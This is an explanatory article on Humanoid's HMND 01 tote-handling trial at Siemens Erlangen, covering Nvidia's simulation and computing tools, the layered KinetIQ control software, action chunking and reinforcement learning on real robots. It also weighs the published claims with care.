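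Isaac Sim is a physics simulator. Engineers load the robot's mechanical design, including the mass of each part and the limits of each joint, and a model of its surroundings. The program then calculates how the robot would move, what forces would act on it and what its cameras would see. NVIDIA says another customer, Noble Machines, places its virtual robot inside a digital twin of a client's factory when the client can provide one.

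Humanoid's simulated robots use the same software interfaces as the real ones, so an engineer can send the same commands to either and find faults in the navigation or remote-control software without risking a 300 kg machine. The company also used Isaac Sim to decide where to put cameras and other sensors, and to check whether the robot could map a space and track its position there.

Isaac Lab trains robots in simulation. Engineers give it a simulated robot, a task and a reward, such as points for walking forwards without falling. Thousands of copies of the robot practise at once, and the program gradually adjusts a policy, the learned rule that turns sensor readings into movements, to earn more reward. Engineers then load the trained policy onto a real robot. The two-legged Alpha collected its 52.5 million seconds of simulated walking practice in two days, about 300 times as fast as real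 time.

Jetson Thor is the part that goes to work with the robot. Camera images, joint positions and an instruction go in, and target movements come out. The circuit board that holds the processor and memory measures 100 by 87 mm, according to CNX Software's *$3499 NVIDIA Jetson AGX Thor Developer Kit features 2070 TOPS Jetson T5000* (2025). It comes in two versions:

| | T5000 | T4000 |
|---|---|---|
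| Peak computing speed, in trillions of operations per second | 2,070 | 1,200 |
| Memory | 128 GB | 64 GB |
| Processor cores | 14 | 12 |
| Power | 40–130 W | 40–75 W |

The speeds in NVIDIA's datasheet apply to calculations with 4-bit numbers, a very coarse format. Models that need more precise numbers run more slowly. Humanoid has not said which version it uses.

The memory is easily large enough for the kind of model Humanoid describes. The company's example has three billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. At two bytes each, they need 6 GB, less than a tenth of the memory on even the smaller board. Memory speed is a tighter constraint. Both boards can move 273 GB per second between memory and processor, so reading all the parameters once takes at least 22 milliseconds, not counting the calculations.

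The robot at Erlangen probably had a Thor on board. In an undated announcement, Humanoid wrote that it was adding the "newly released" computer to both Alpha prototypes. Thor's developer kit went on sale in August 2025, a month before the wheeled robot's launch, so Humanoid must have designed at least part of the machine before it could buy one. When the company presented the two-legged version in December, it had an older Nvidia computer, the Jetson Orin AGX, and an Intel processor. A trial in the autumn of 2025 would have taken place while Humanoid was switching computers.

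### Seven months, compared with what?

Humanoid calls its method "simulation-first" hardware design. Before ordering parts, engineers simulate the movements the robot will need to make, such as lifting a tote at arm's length, and record the torque on every joint. They use the results to choose the actuators (the motors and gears that drive the joints).

Design choices depend on one another. A stronger elbow motor weighs more, so the shoulder may need a stronger motor too. An extra kilogram 30 cm from the shoulder adds about 3 newton metres of torque at the shoulder. The added mass also changes the robot's balance. In a simulator, the team can change the motor and rerun the movement the same day instead of building another arm.

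Simulation-first design is sensible and very probably saved time. In April, Siemens made the more precise claim that this approach had cut prototype development "from a typical 18–24 months to just 7 months".

The "cut" from 18 months to seven compares Humanoid's first robot with unnamed projects at other companies. Humanoid referred to "typical" hardware cycles in January and an "industry average" in December, but gave no source either time, so there is no way to check whether those projects had comparable teams or were trying to build anything as simple as a robot on wheels.

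The company's own figures are also inconsistent. At the September launch it claimed "twice the development speed" of traditional methods, which would put the baseline at 14 months. Going from 18–24 months to seven would instead make development about 2.6 to 3.4 times as fast. On its product page, Humanoid still calls the wheeled robot "the fastest-developed humanoid", although it says it built the two-legged one in five months.

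It is also unclear what the seven months covered. Oitzman writes that Humanoid went from concept to a functional prototype in that time, while according to the January announcement it "designed" its prototypes. If the period ended with the September launch, it began in about February 2025. The company already existed by then, and early studies could have come before the official start.

Humanoid credited its development speed to its AI and simulation tools, but also to a "second-mover advantage" and to veteran engineers who had built complex systems before, according to a report on a robotics conference in London. A newcomer can avoid mistakes that delayed earlier companies by months. Using wheels also let the designers avoid the hardest part of a humanoid, its legs. The most detailed example of simulation-first design that Humanoid has given is a comparison of six leg configurations, all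 for the two-legged version.

Building a prototype in seven months is still a notable achievement for a new company, if the figure is right. The evidence supports a fast project in which simulation played a part, but not the claim that Nvidia's software saved 11 to 17 months.

### What did the tote task need?

Of Nvidia's tools, Isaac Lab probably contributed least to moving totes at Erlangen. Humanoid's best-documented use of it is teaching robots to walk, and the robot in the factory had no legs. A conventional mathematical controller moves the arms and torso on both versions of the robot, and the models that handle objects were still learning from human demonstrations at the time. However, the January announcement lists manipulation among the skills Humanoid was improving in Isaac Lab, so the software may have contributed something. Nvidia says a related tool, Isaac Lab-Arena, can test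 policies trained in other ways, but Humanoid has not mentioned using it.

Isaac Sim was useful earlier, for designing the robot and testing its navigation. For the task itself, the engineers used their replica of the workstation instead of relying on simulation alone. Simulators model the motion of rigid bodies well, but are much worse at details such as how a worn plastic tote sticks to the one below it.

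Nvidia's data-centre hardware, which is not among the three products, may have been its most important contribution to the tote-handling. Humanoid uses it to train its vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The company says this has reduced the final stage of training for a new task to a few hours, and that it can train a policy from scratch and have it running on a robot within 24 hours. At that speed, a team in a two-week trial could collect examples of a failure one day and try a corrected model the next. Oitzman attributes the 24-hour figure to training in simulation, but Humanoid mentions it right after the data-centre hardware and doesn't attribute it to either.

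Other companies also make simulators and processors, so none of this required Nvidia's. Neither Humanoid nor Siemens has compared the project with one that used different tools, so how much Nvidia's technology contributed is a matter of judgement.

### On board or in the cloud?

Humanoid runs its movement models both on its robots and on remote servers. According to its software overview, a remote server lets the team try a new or larger model immediately, without first adapting it to the robot's smaller computer. But network delay can make the robot pause between movements. Humanoid reduces these pauses by having the model compute the next one or two seconds of movement while the robot is still carrying out the previous movement.

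The best evidence for on-board computing at Erlangen is a remark by Deepu Talla, who heads Nvidia's robotics business. In the April announcement, he included "real-time edge inference" in the technology that Humanoid had deployed. Edge inference means running a trained model close to where the data is produced rather than in a distant data centre. Siemens also listed Jetson Thor "for edge compute". But a server elsewhere in the factory would also count as edge computing, and both statements describe the product in general terms. In its January account of the trial, Humanoid did not say where the models ran.

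Thor could probably have run the model. Humanoid reports that its three-billion-parameter model takes about 34 milliseconds per calculation on an H100, a much more powerful Nvidia chip for data centres. If Thor took five times as long, each result would take 170 milliseconds. That is too slow for the ten updates a second that Humanoid aims for, but the result would still arrive well before the robot finished the one or two seconds of movement already under way.

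There is also reason to suspect that the team used the cloud for at least part of the trial. Remote servers make it easy to change a model quickly, and engineers make such changes during a proof of concept. A separate part of the software plans the robot's work, and Stasinopoulos named Google's Gemini, which normally runs in Google's data centres, as the kind of model it uses. The planner can tolerate delays that would disturb a moving arm, and it would not have needed to use such a model often because emptying a stack of totes takes little planning.

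The movement model most likely ran on the robot and some of the planning ran elsewhere, but the published evidence can't rule out that the arms depended on a remote server. Running the movement model on board matters to a factory because a lost connection need not interrupt a lift. A robot that relied on the cloud might stop with a tote in its grippers, and it could work only by sending pictures from inside the plant out of the building.

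## How does the software turn an instruction into a moved container?

KinetIQ, the software that runs the HMND 01, divides the work into four layers. The top layer assigns jobs to a fleet of robots, and the next plans the steps for a single robot. A neural network turns each step into target positions for the hands, and a controller works out how every joint has to move to reach them. Humanoid numbers the layers from System 3 at the top to System 0 at the bottom. The names extend "System 1" and "System 2", terms the psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised for fast and slow thinking.

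The table combines the company's software overview with Humanoid's *Introducing KinetIQ*, the announcement that first described the system. A pose is a position and an orientation.

| Layer | Input | Output | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 3 (fleet) | Orders from the factory's software, state of the robots | A task for each robot | Seconds to minutes, or longer |
| System 2 (one robot) | The task, camera images, progress reports | The next step, as a written instruction | Seconds to minutes |
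| System 1 (movement) | The instruction, camera images, the robot's own state | Target poses for the hands and torso | 5–10 predictions a second |
| System 0 (joints) | Target poses, readings from the joints | Joint commands | 50 a second |

Beneath System 0, a simpler control loop runs 1,000 times a second. At the Erlangen pace of one tote a minute, System 1 would make 300 to 600 predictions per tote, System 0 would send 3,000 sets of joint commands, and the control loop would run 60,000 times. The two upper layers might act only a few times per tote.

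Humanoid first published these details in its announcement of 5 February 2026, three weeks after it reported the trial complete. The company did not name the control software in its report on the trial. In April Siemens called the HMND 01 "powered by KinetIQ", but it was describing the product and gave no version number. Neither company has documented which version ran at Erlangen.

The robot at Erlangen most likely used a vision-language-action model (VLA) with some kind of joint controller beneath it. Humanoid writes in its overview that it had no older software to carry over and used VLAs from the start as its main tool for handling objects. It is much less certain that the robot had the planning layers in their published form, since a two-week test with one robot and one task could have run without them.

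### From an order to a next step

When a factory's software orders a stack of eight totes to be moved to a conveyor, for example, System 3 receives the order with the expected outcome and any standard procedure for the job. System 3 picks a robot and can send another to take over if the first has to leave the workstation. It also reports progress, completion and problems to the factory's software, according to The Robot Report's *KinetIQ framework from Humanoid orchestrates robot fleets* (2026).

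Humanoid compares its workflows to Petri nets, diagrams that show a process as places with tokens that move between them. The tote job could have one place for totes on the stack, one for idle robots and one for free space at the pickup point. "Move a tote" can start only when all three hold a token. If a worker has not yet collected the previous tote, the third place is empty, so the robot waits or System 3 gives it other work. Humanoid's workflows can also change while the work is under way, for instance when a robot fails or priorities shift.

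At Erlangen, one robot handled one stack at a time, so there was almost nothing to allocate and a start button could have replaced System 3.

System 2 receives the task "empty this stack onto the conveyor" and breaks it into steps. It uses a language model that also takes in images, and it treats everything the robot can do as a tool to call, much as a chatbot can call a calculator. The tools include driving to a place, lifting a tote, and housekeeping operations such as working out the robot's position again or resetting hardware. Each tool has preconditions and known outcomes. For example, the robot can't put down a tote it isn't holding, so "lift the tote" has to come first.

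A plausible plan would be to drive to the stack, lift the top tote, drive to the conveyor, put the tote down, check that it is there and start again. Humanoid says System 2 can save such a plan and reuse it, including on other robots. That suits destacking, because every tote needs the same steps and a large model does not have to generate the plan again each time.

System 2 works only with separate, named states, such as "tote in hands" or "stack empty", not with centimetres or joint angles. This lets it tolerate network delays and makes the robot's behaviour easier to check. To find out why the robot drove back to the stack, an engineer can read the steps in ordinary language, whereas the reasons for a particular hand movement lie in billions of network parameters.

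### From words to hand positions

System 1 receives a short instruction, such as Humanoid's example "lift the tote". The VLA combines it with images from several cameras and the robot's current state to produce target poses for the hands and, where needed, the torso.

The larger part of the network is its backbone, a vision-language model trained on huge numbers of images and texts from the internet. It supplies general knowledge of what objects look like and what words refer to, so the robot's trainers don't have to teach it from scratch what a container is, though they still have to teach it how to lift one. Humanoid acknowledges that these backbones capture physics poorly because they learned mostly from still images and descriptions. A photograph of stacked totes, for example, shows little about how hard the robot must pull to separate them. The company expects models trained to generate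 video to do better, and says it designed KinetIQ so that such models can replace the current backbone.

An action head attached to the backbone turns its output into movement. There are two main designs. The first, called autoregressive, generates movements as discrete symbols, one after another, as a chatbot generates text. *When to Switch* (2026), a paper on robot control, notes that early VLAs such as Google's RT-2 work this way. The design requires dividing each range of movement into steps. With 256 steps over one metre, neighbouring positions are about 4 mm apart.

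Many later models use flow matching, which produces a whole sequence of exact positions together. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes the training. It mixes a demonstrated action *a* with a random number *ε* as *τa* + (1 − *τ*)*ε*, where *τ* runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the real action). The network is trained on mixtures from across this range to predict the direction from the noise to the action. In use, it starts from noise and follows that direction in a few steps. If the random start is a hand height of 0.6 m and the right height is 1.1 m, five equal steps lead through 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 to 1.1 m. The model does this for all the numbers in the sequence at once.

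Starting from noise lets the network learn from demonstrations that differ. Human demonstrators may have gripped the same tote sometimes nearer the front and sometimes nearer the back. A network trained to predict the average would aim between the two, where there may be nothing to hold. With flow matching, different random starts can lead to different complete grasps.

KinetIQ supports both designs. In an article dated 25 June 2026, Humanoid wrote that its models for handling objects use flow matching. The tote model at Erlangen probably used it too, though the company has not confirmed this.

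The system is less flexible than the written instruction suggests, because System 2 chooses from a set of trained skills. Humanoid says VLAs cannot yet perform arbitrary new tasks without training. "Lift the tote" works because people have demonstrated tote-lifting by remote control and the network has been trained to connect those words with those movements. The company tries to reduce the effort each new skill takes, for instance by building one skill from several parts. It can then collect many examples of the difficult part, such as gripping, and only a few of carrying something already in the robot's hands.

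A model that outputs poses rather than joint commands can also work on both wheeled and legged robots, because a target such as "left hand here, palm facing right" means the same thing on either. People can also record such targets without a robot, using a handheld gripper fitted with sensors.

### Moving while the model calculates

System 1 predicts an action chunk, a sequence of targets covering the next one or two seconds at 30 to 50 targets a second. It does this because, with only one target per prediction, the hands would receive a new target every 100 to 200 milliseconds and move in visible steps. In the June article, the chunk is two seconds long at 30 targets a second, or 60 actions. The robot normally carries out only the first 200 milliseconds, or six actions, before the model makes a new prediction from fresh images.

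The software discards nine-tenths of every plan. The unused part is a reserve for delays, and Humanoid says that learning to predict further ahead also generally improves the model.

KinetIQ calculates the next chunk while the robot is moving, a method called asynchronous inference. Stopping the robot for each calculation would be simpler, but pausing five times a second would slow it down and make its motion unlike the demonstrations used to train the model.

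The robot has moved by the time the model produces its next chunk of actions. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) separates this difficulty into three problems: the new chunk may not continue smoothly from the old one, it relies on an outdated image, and its actions cannot respond to anything that happens after the model has produced them.

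Humanoid addresses the joining problem with prefix conditioning. The model receives the image and the actions the robot will carry out during the calculation. It learns to copy these actions into the start of the new chunk and continue smoothly from there. The example below uses the 60-action chunks from the June article and an invented calculation time of 100 milliseconds, or three actions.

| Time | Robot carries out | Model |
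|---|---|---|
| 0–100 ms | Actions 7–9 of chunk A | Calculates chunk B from an image taken at 0 ms and actions 7–9 of chunk A |
| 100–200 ms | Actions 4–6 of chunk B | Waits |
| 200–300 ms | Actions 7–9 of chunk B | Calculates chunk C from an image taken at 200 ms and actions 7–9 of chunk B |

Chunk B begins at 0 ms, so the time for its first three actions has passed before the chunk is ready. These three actions, the prefix, are copies of actions 7 to 9 of chunk A, and the robot goes straight from the ninth action of A to the fourth of B. Without the prefix, chunk A might be moving the hand towards the front of the tote's rim while chunk B, generated from a different random number, moved it towards the back. The switch would then cause a jerk, possibly just as the fingers were closing.

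If chunk B is late, the robot can continue with chunk A, which has 54 actions left at 0 ms, enough for 1.8 seconds. But by the end of chunk A, the robot would be following a plan based on an image about two seconds old.

Other groups have solved the same problem in similar ways. Humanoid names *Training-Time Action Conditioning*, from the American robot AI company Physical Intelligence, as the closest published method. The researchers trained a model with random delays of up to 200 milliseconds and tested it on building cardboard boxes and making espresso. The model ran on a remote server with a total delay of 108 milliseconds and was faster at both tasks than a version that paused between chunks. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) describes a model from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi that is also fed the actions still to come, with a delay of 80 milliseconds on a high-end graphics card.

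An older approach, introduced in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025), does not require special training. It freezes the actions the robot is about to carry out and makes the model fill in the rest to match, much as image software fills a hole in a photograph. Humanoid rejected it because it slows down every prediction and works only with flow matching. In the espresso and box tests, it raised the delay from 108 to 135 milliseconds, although the robot did the tasks about equally well with either method.

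These experiments suggest that Humanoid's choice is sound but has limits. Agouzoul tested the Physical Intelligence method on 40 simulated tasks for a robot arm. With no delay, the robot succeeded about 60% of the time. With a delay of 20 control steps, or 400 milliseconds at 50 actions a second, success fell to between 25% and 33%, depending on the training. Switching chunks without any correction did worse, at 10–12%. A prefix can make two plans join up, but the new plan is still based on an old image. A method that adjusts each action using the latest camera image did much better, at about 58%.

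Delay should affect Humanoid's robot less than it affected the simulated arm. The arm carried out all 50 actions in each chunk before starting the next, whereas the HMND 01 normally replans after six. The delay may also be much shorter. Agouzoul quotes an estimate of 53 milliseconds for π0, a Physical Intelligence model, on a Jetson Thor, the type of computer Humanoid uses on board. For a slow connection to a distant server, the estimate is 273 milliseconds, which is longer than the 200 milliseconds between Humanoid's predictions. With such a connection, a robot would have to replan less often.

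A short delay also matters little in destacking, because stacked totes stay still and an image from a tenth of a second ago is usually still accurate. The main exceptions are when the hands touch a tote, which can shift or stick, and when a person comes close.

Prefix conditioning caused a problem when Humanoid began training by trial and error. The rewards covered only actions the robot carried out, so nothing trained the model to keep copying the prefix accurately. Small errors passed from one chunk to the next, and an arm not used in the task slowly drifted out of position. The company fixed this by penalising inaccurate copies. The problem probably did not arise at Erlangen, where the models were still learning from demonstrations.

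### From hand positions to joint angles

System 0 receives the target poses and calculates the joint movements. For the arms, torso and head, Humanoid's overview describes a classical method called inverse kinematics, which calculates the joint angles needed to put the hand in a desired position.

A simplified example is an arm that moves in one plane, with an upper arm and a forearm of 40 cm each. By the law of cosines, the angle inside the elbow must be about 97 degrees to put the hand 60 cm from the shoulder. To reach 10 cm further, the elbow opens to 122 degrees. At 80 cm the arm is straight, and beyond that no elbow angle works unless the torso or the base moves.

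Even this simple arm can reach most points in two ways, with the elbow up or down. A robot with a movable torso can do so in infinitely many ways, because it can lean further forward and extend its arms less, or lean less and extend them more. Humanoid's controller lets the software choose among these for each task, such as moving only the arms for precise work or also using the torso to reach a low tote.

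The loop that runs 1,000 times a second then makes the joints slightly springy. It runs 20 times for each command from System 0, so if the tote hits the edge of the conveyor, the arm can start to give way before the next command arrives, and long before the VLA has processed an image of the collision.

Humanoid's two descriptions of this layer contradict each other. The February announcement says System 0 uses whole-body control trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error) on both wheeled and two-legged robots. The overview says both types of robot use inverse kinematics for the upper body, and the learned policy controls only the legs.

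The overview is more convincing, at least for the tote task. It explains the choice in detail, and its reasons suit a factory. The method is predictable and can enforce rules that a learned policy might break. The announcement gives the training time as roughly 15,000 hours of simulated experience, which is close to the 52.5 million seconds (about 14,600 hours) that Humanoid reported for teaching its two-legged robot to walk. The announcement was therefore probably describing the walking policy and extended it too broadly to the wheeled robot. Humanoid may also have changed the software between the two texts, or the wheeled robot may have a learned component that the overview leaves out. The wheels may well have their own controller, since the overview lists navigation among System 2's tools.

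### Two hands on one tote

When a robot holds a tote with both hands, its arms and the tote form a closed loop, which engineers call a closed kinematic chain. Every movement has to keep that loop intact, a constraint that a single arm does not have. *Fast Coordinated Bimanual Motion Planning With Hard Constraints* (2026) explains that this makes planning harder because it rules out most combinations of joint angles.

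Describing the pose of one hand takes six numbers, three for position and three for orientation, so two free hands need 12. If both hold the same rigid tote, the pose of one determines the pose of the other, and the six numbers for the tote's position and orientation are enough to describe both. If the arms still receive 12 independent targets, small mismatches between the targets put force on the tote.

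*Dual-Arm Box Manipulation via Online Inertial Estimation and Convex Wrench Optimization* (Wong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calculates the force from a springy arm by multiplying the arm's stiffness by the gap between the hand's target and its actual position. Suppose the hands grip a rigid tote at points 40 cm apart, but their targets are 36 cm apart. Each hand is 2 cm short of its target. With an invented stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre, each pushes inwards with 2,000 × 0.02 = 40 newtons, about the weight of 4 kg. If the targets are 44 cm apart, the hands pull outwards just as hard. A VLA that learned from human demonstrations could easily make errors of this size, because its training does not guarantee any exact distance.

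When the robot has gripped the tote, KinetIQ's System 1 can switch on a constraint in System 0 that fixes the pose of one hand relative to the other. The hands can then lift, turn and carry the tote, but the controller won't move them closer together, further apart or out of line. Humanoid says this prevents excessive force. When the tote is on the conveyor, System 1 can switch the constraint off and let the hands separate.

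Research robots use the same principle. *FACTO* (2026) presents a method for planning arm movements that keeps the distance between the two grippers constant and can also fix their relative orientation. *Fast Coordinated Bimanual Motion Planning* makes one arm the leader and calculates the other's joint angles from it. Humanoid has not published how its controller enforces the rule.

The constraint preserves the relative pose of the hands, whether or not they have a good grip. If the fingers have closed with the rim slightly bent, the strain probably remains until the robot lets go or the springy joints absorb it. The constraint also doesn't account for the tote's contents. Wong and colleagues point out that boxes that look the same can differ in weight and balance, and that too little force lets them slip. Their robot lifts a box slightly, estimates its mass and centre of gravity from the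 forces at its hands, and then calculates how hard to press. This matters most for robots that, like theirs, hold a box by pressing on its sides. A gripper that closes around a rim relies less on pressing inwards, though an unevenly loaded tote can still twist in it.

For its later training runs, Humanoid added another safeguard against excessive force, because robots that learn by trial and error sometimes try damaging movements. When the force at the wrist exceeds a limit, the robot stops and runs its last few commands backwards to retract the arm. Humanoid has not said whether the robot at Erlangen had this safeguard.

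### How the robot detects a stalled lift

A robot may follow its instructions perfectly and still make no progress, for example if it keeps pulling at a tote that is stuck to the one below. To detect this, System 1 has an additional output that estimates the number of steps left until the task succeeds.

Suppose a lift normally takes eight seconds. After two seconds, the estimated time remaining should be about six seconds, and after four seconds it should be about four. If the gripper then slips off the rim, the estimate might stay at four or rise back to six. System 2 can therefore use a falling estimate as a sign that the lift is on track, and detect a problem when the estimate stops falling. An ordinary time limit would catch the failure only when the time ran out, and it might interrupt a slow lift that was about to succeed.

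There is good evidence that such estimates can work. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a Physical Intelligence model to predict how many steps remained until success on tasks such as folding laundry. In their examples, the predicted number rose when the robot made a mistake and fell when it made progress. Similarly, in *PF-RL* (2026), a related measure of progress levelled off or fell after failed grasps and slips, then recovered when the robot did. But these are selected examples, so they do not show how often an estimate raises a false alarm or misses a failure.

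Humanoid has not published such error rates either, but its June article shows why they would be useful. In a later test, in which the robot handed objects to people, it sometimes failed by reporting a grasp it had not made. If something similar happened during destacking, the robot could drive to the conveyor without a tote, go through the motions of putting one down and return for the next. A separate check that the tote had arrived would catch this, and Humanoid includes verification among the steps System 2 can plan.

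The model can also use the estimate to choose between several proposed chunks, by predicting how quickly each would finish the task and picking the fastest. This requires more computing for each movement. Humanoid presents it as an option and doesn't report results for it.

### Retry, try something else, get help

The VLA makes the quickest corrections without System 2. It works from new images several times a second, so if the hand comes down beside the rim, it can adjust the hand's position or open the gripper and reach again. Humanoid says it generally trains its models to recover this way.

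If the estimated time to completion stops falling, System 2 can call the same skill again, which makes sense after a chance failure, such as fingers closing a moment too early. If the cause is still there, System 2 can change its approach. It might have the robot work out its position again, drive up to the stack from a slightly different angle or reset an unresponsive gripper. In the handover test, the model also followed instructions about which arm to use, which would give System 2 another option for one-handed jobs.

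When these attempts fail, System 2 passes the problem up to System 3. In a fleet, System 3 could give the task to another robot, but at Erlangen the only remaining option would have been a person. Humanoid describes two ways for that person to help, either on site or remotely:

- **By instruction.** The operator types or says what the robot should do differently, and System 2 makes a new plan. For a crooked stack, "take the tote from the other side" might be enough. The robot still makes the movements itself, so this works only if it has already learned the skills involved.
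- **By direct control.** The operator steers the robot by teleoperation or moves individual joints, which bypasses the VLA. This is slower and takes more skill, but it can free a gripper caught under a handle, a situation that may not have occurred in any demonstration.

Neither can solve every problem. If a tote has fallen behind the conveyor, where the arms can't reach it, someone has to walk over and pick it up.

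Humanoid records the instructions people give and uses them to improve the system, so that the robot can handle similar problems alone in future. A pilot project with frequent interventions can therefore still be valuable to the company, though it may be less valuable to a factory that is paying for the robot's work.

Help by instruction also makes the autonomous success rate from Erlangen harder to interpret. If an operator typed one sentence and the robot then lifted the tote by itself, Humanoid could have counted the move as either autonomous or assisted. The company has not said whether the Erlangen robot could take such instructions.

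## How can success rates rise from 90% towards 99.9%?

At the time of the Erlangen trial, the robot's models still learned to handle objects by imitating people who steered a robot by remote control. That was enough for a success rate above 90%. A robot that makes 480 attempts in an eight-hour shift fails 48 times per shift at 90%, about five times at 99%, and about once every two shifts at 99.9%, Humanoid's target for regular use.

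In June 2026 Humanoid published KinetIQ Ascend, a method that adds reinforcement learning (RL) on real robots. The robot practises a task for days, and training makes it more likely to repeat the movements that led to success. There is good evidence that this makes the robots much more reliable. Humanoid also claims that more practice will take them to a 99.9% success rate and beyond, but this is still an extrapolation.

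### Why imitation stalls

People work slowly when they control a robot remotely, and a network that copies their demonstrations also copies their pace and their fumbles. *RL-100* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes the slowness to delays in what operators see and in how the robot responds, which make them move cautiously.

Rare failures are a harder problem. Suppose a tote sticks to the one below it once in 500 lifts. Operators would have to record about 50,000 ordinary lifts to collect 100 examples. They could stage the failure instead, but only if someone had anticipated it.

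Demonstrations also contain almost no information about the consequences of mistakes. Imitation training typically penalizes a grip 1 cm to the left of the recorded one as much as a grip 1 cm to the right, even if only the second would drop the tote.

Humanoid adds a subtler cause, called causal confusion. Operators remember what happened earlier and may see the scene from a different angle, so the network's inputs don't always include the reason for their actions. In an invented example, operators lift the next tote only after a colleague has cleared the conveyor. The network might learn to lift whenever a person steps away, and the robot might then pause when nobody is there.

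One approach is to let people take over when the robot goes wrong and add their corrections to the training data. *EXPO-FT* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a robot arm on eight tasks. The average rose only from 20.5 to 22.1 successes in 30 trials, and the robot got worse on two tasks.

However, imitation learning does not stall at a fixed success rate. In January, Humanoid reported a 97% success rate from the Ford trial, months before it published any results on using RL to handle objects.

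### Playing the movements back faster

The cheapest way to overcome slow demonstrations is to run the learned movements at a higher speed. In its software overview, Humanoid describes a comparison on machine feeding, the job of moving steel bearing rings from a bin to a conveyor. The engineers trained three policies on the same recordings:

- One ran at the recorded speed.
- One ran 2.6 times as fast throughout.
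- For one, the engineers sped up the recordings before training, but kept delicate parts such as grasping at their original pace.

The uniform speed-up made the arms faster, but the grippers could not keep up, so both the success rate and throughput fell. Selective speed-up lowered the success rate much less and gave better throughput.

Suppose a hypothetical pick takes ten seconds, including two for the grasp. Running all of it 2.6 times as fast would cut it to 3.8 seconds, while speeding up everything except the grasp would cut it to 5.1 seconds. The slower grasp adds just over a second to each pick, but a single missed grasp would waste more time than that.

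*PathTime-VLA* (2026) reports a similar effect in independent tests. At three times the normal speed, a robot's successes at opening a microwave fell from 19 out of 20 to 16, and on a task with tape and a drawer they fell from 19 to 5. Peg insertion was barely affected. Someone therefore has to judge, task by task, which movements can go faster. Humanoid acknowledges that its remedy fails if pushed too far.

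### How KinetIQ Ascend trains a robot

Training starts from a policy that has already learned the task by imitation. The main reward is for success, so a robot that never succeeded would have almost nothing to learn from. Humanoid also trains a second copy of the network, the critic, to estimate how well an attempt is going.

The robots practise on real hardware. Each one runs the policy on its own Jetson Thor computer and sends a record of its attempts to a server, which updates the policy and sends it back. Humanoid develops its RL methods in simulation, but says it is still hard to simulate grippers, objects and the contact between them accurately for many different tasks.

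The robot receives a reward for completing the task and a small penalty for easily detected mistakes, such as a missed grasp. The reward counts for less the later it arrives, so there is no separate bonus for speed. If it lost 1% of its value every second, a success after 23 seconds would earn 79% of the full reward, and one after 13 seconds would earn 88%.

To find better movements, the robot has to try some that differ from those it has learned, so during practice the software adds extra noise at one of the steps flow matching uses to build a movement. This noise also makes it practical to calculate how likely the policy was to choose a particular action. Humanoid wrote in its earlier overview that RL for models of this kind was still "emerging" and that much of its RL work used autoregressive models instead.

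The update rule is a version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used RL algorithm. It relies on two quantities:

- The advantage, *A*, is how much better an attempt turned out than the critic expected. If the critic expected success with 80% probability, a success gives an advantage of about +0.2 and a failure about −0.8.
- The ratio, *r*, is the probability of the action under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that chose it.

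PPO adjusts the network to increase the smaller of *rA* and *r′A*, where *r′* is *r* limited to a narrow range, typically 0.8 to 1.2. Once a good action has become 20% more likely, raising its probability further brings no gain in that round, so one lucky lift can't change the policy too much.

Even small rounding differences between the robot's computer and the server's chips distort *r*. Humanoid found that training progressed more slowly with the probabilities the robot reported, so the server recalculates them.

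To teach the robot to work faster, Humanoid raises the playback speed in steps. In one run, the policy averaged a reward of about 0.8 at its original speed of 60 targets a second. At 75, the reward fell to about 0.4, then recovered with more training. The engineers then raised the speed to 90. Going straight from 60 to 90 would have lowered the reward so far that training might not have recovered.

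Practice can also break the robot, so a safeguard stops the arm when the force at the wrist gets too high. This also ends the attempt, and the robot loses its chance of a reward. Over a run, the robot learned to avoid these forceful contacts, and the safeguard triggered less and less often.

#### The drifting arm

During long training runs, an idle arm drifted out of position because the model no longer accurately copied the actions already under way into each new chunk of movements.

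The robot could get slightly more reward in the short run by joining its action chunks less smoothly. But the errors grew until the model was receiving inputs unlike any it had learned from. Eventually the robot's joints oscillated and training broke down.

Humanoid's penalty for inaccurate copies is one part of the total that training tries to reduce:

total loss = PPO loss + *a* × critic error + *b* × copying error

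The weights *a* and *b* set how much each error counts. The copying penalty applies to every chunk, whether or not the attempt succeeded. The run remained stable with this penalty, but without it the copying error peaked when the arm had drifted furthest.

#### Who put the totes back?

After each attempt, a person or machine has to reset the scene by returning rings from the conveyor to the bin, or a lifted tote to the table. Humanoid says that training ran around the clock and that software could automatically judge whether a ring pick had succeeded. It does not explain how it reset the scene or how many people supervised the robots.

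The method requires human labour. In the work by Amin and colleagues at Physical Intelligence, people had to label results, reset the task and sometimes intervene. Humanoid wants to use supervisors' corrections in factories as signs of failure for further training, but it presents this as a plan for deployed fleets.

### What the three tests found

During training, Humanoid used the old policy for about a tenth of attempts so its engineers could compare it with the new one under the same conditions. In one run, the average reward rose from about 0.6 to 0.75, but the old policy improved just as much because the surroundings had become easier, and RL had contributed nothing. The company says it measured all the gains below against the old policy running at the same time.

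| | Feeding rings | Handing over bottles | Lifting totes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on the robot | About 5 days | About 3 days | About 4 days |
| Success measured per | Grasp | Handover | Lift |
| Success rate | 60% → 67% | 80% → 98% | 77.6% → 98.9% |
| Failures in 480 attempts | 192 → 158 | 96 → 10 | 108 → 5 |
| Throughput | 291 → 412 rings an hour | Up 85% | 122 → 279 totes an hour |
| Average time | 27.2 → 19.5 seconds per cycle | Down 35% | 22.9 → 12.8 seconds per lift |

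Humanoid's text doesn't say how many trials any of the tests included, but the tote result gives a rough minimum. With one failure, the success rate would round to 98.9% only if the robot made at least 87 attempts. If it made only 87, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 94% to 99.8%, which is between 30 failures and one failure per 480 attempts. Even then, the improvement from 77.6% would be far too large to be luck.

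In the ring test, the robot practised only the hard part, picking rings out of the bin, but it became faster at the whole job, which includes moving them to the conveyor. Almost all of the 42% gain came from speed. The robot moved about 2.2 rings per cycle before and after training, but each cycle took 28% less time. A third of its grasps still failed, and it made up for them by trying again.

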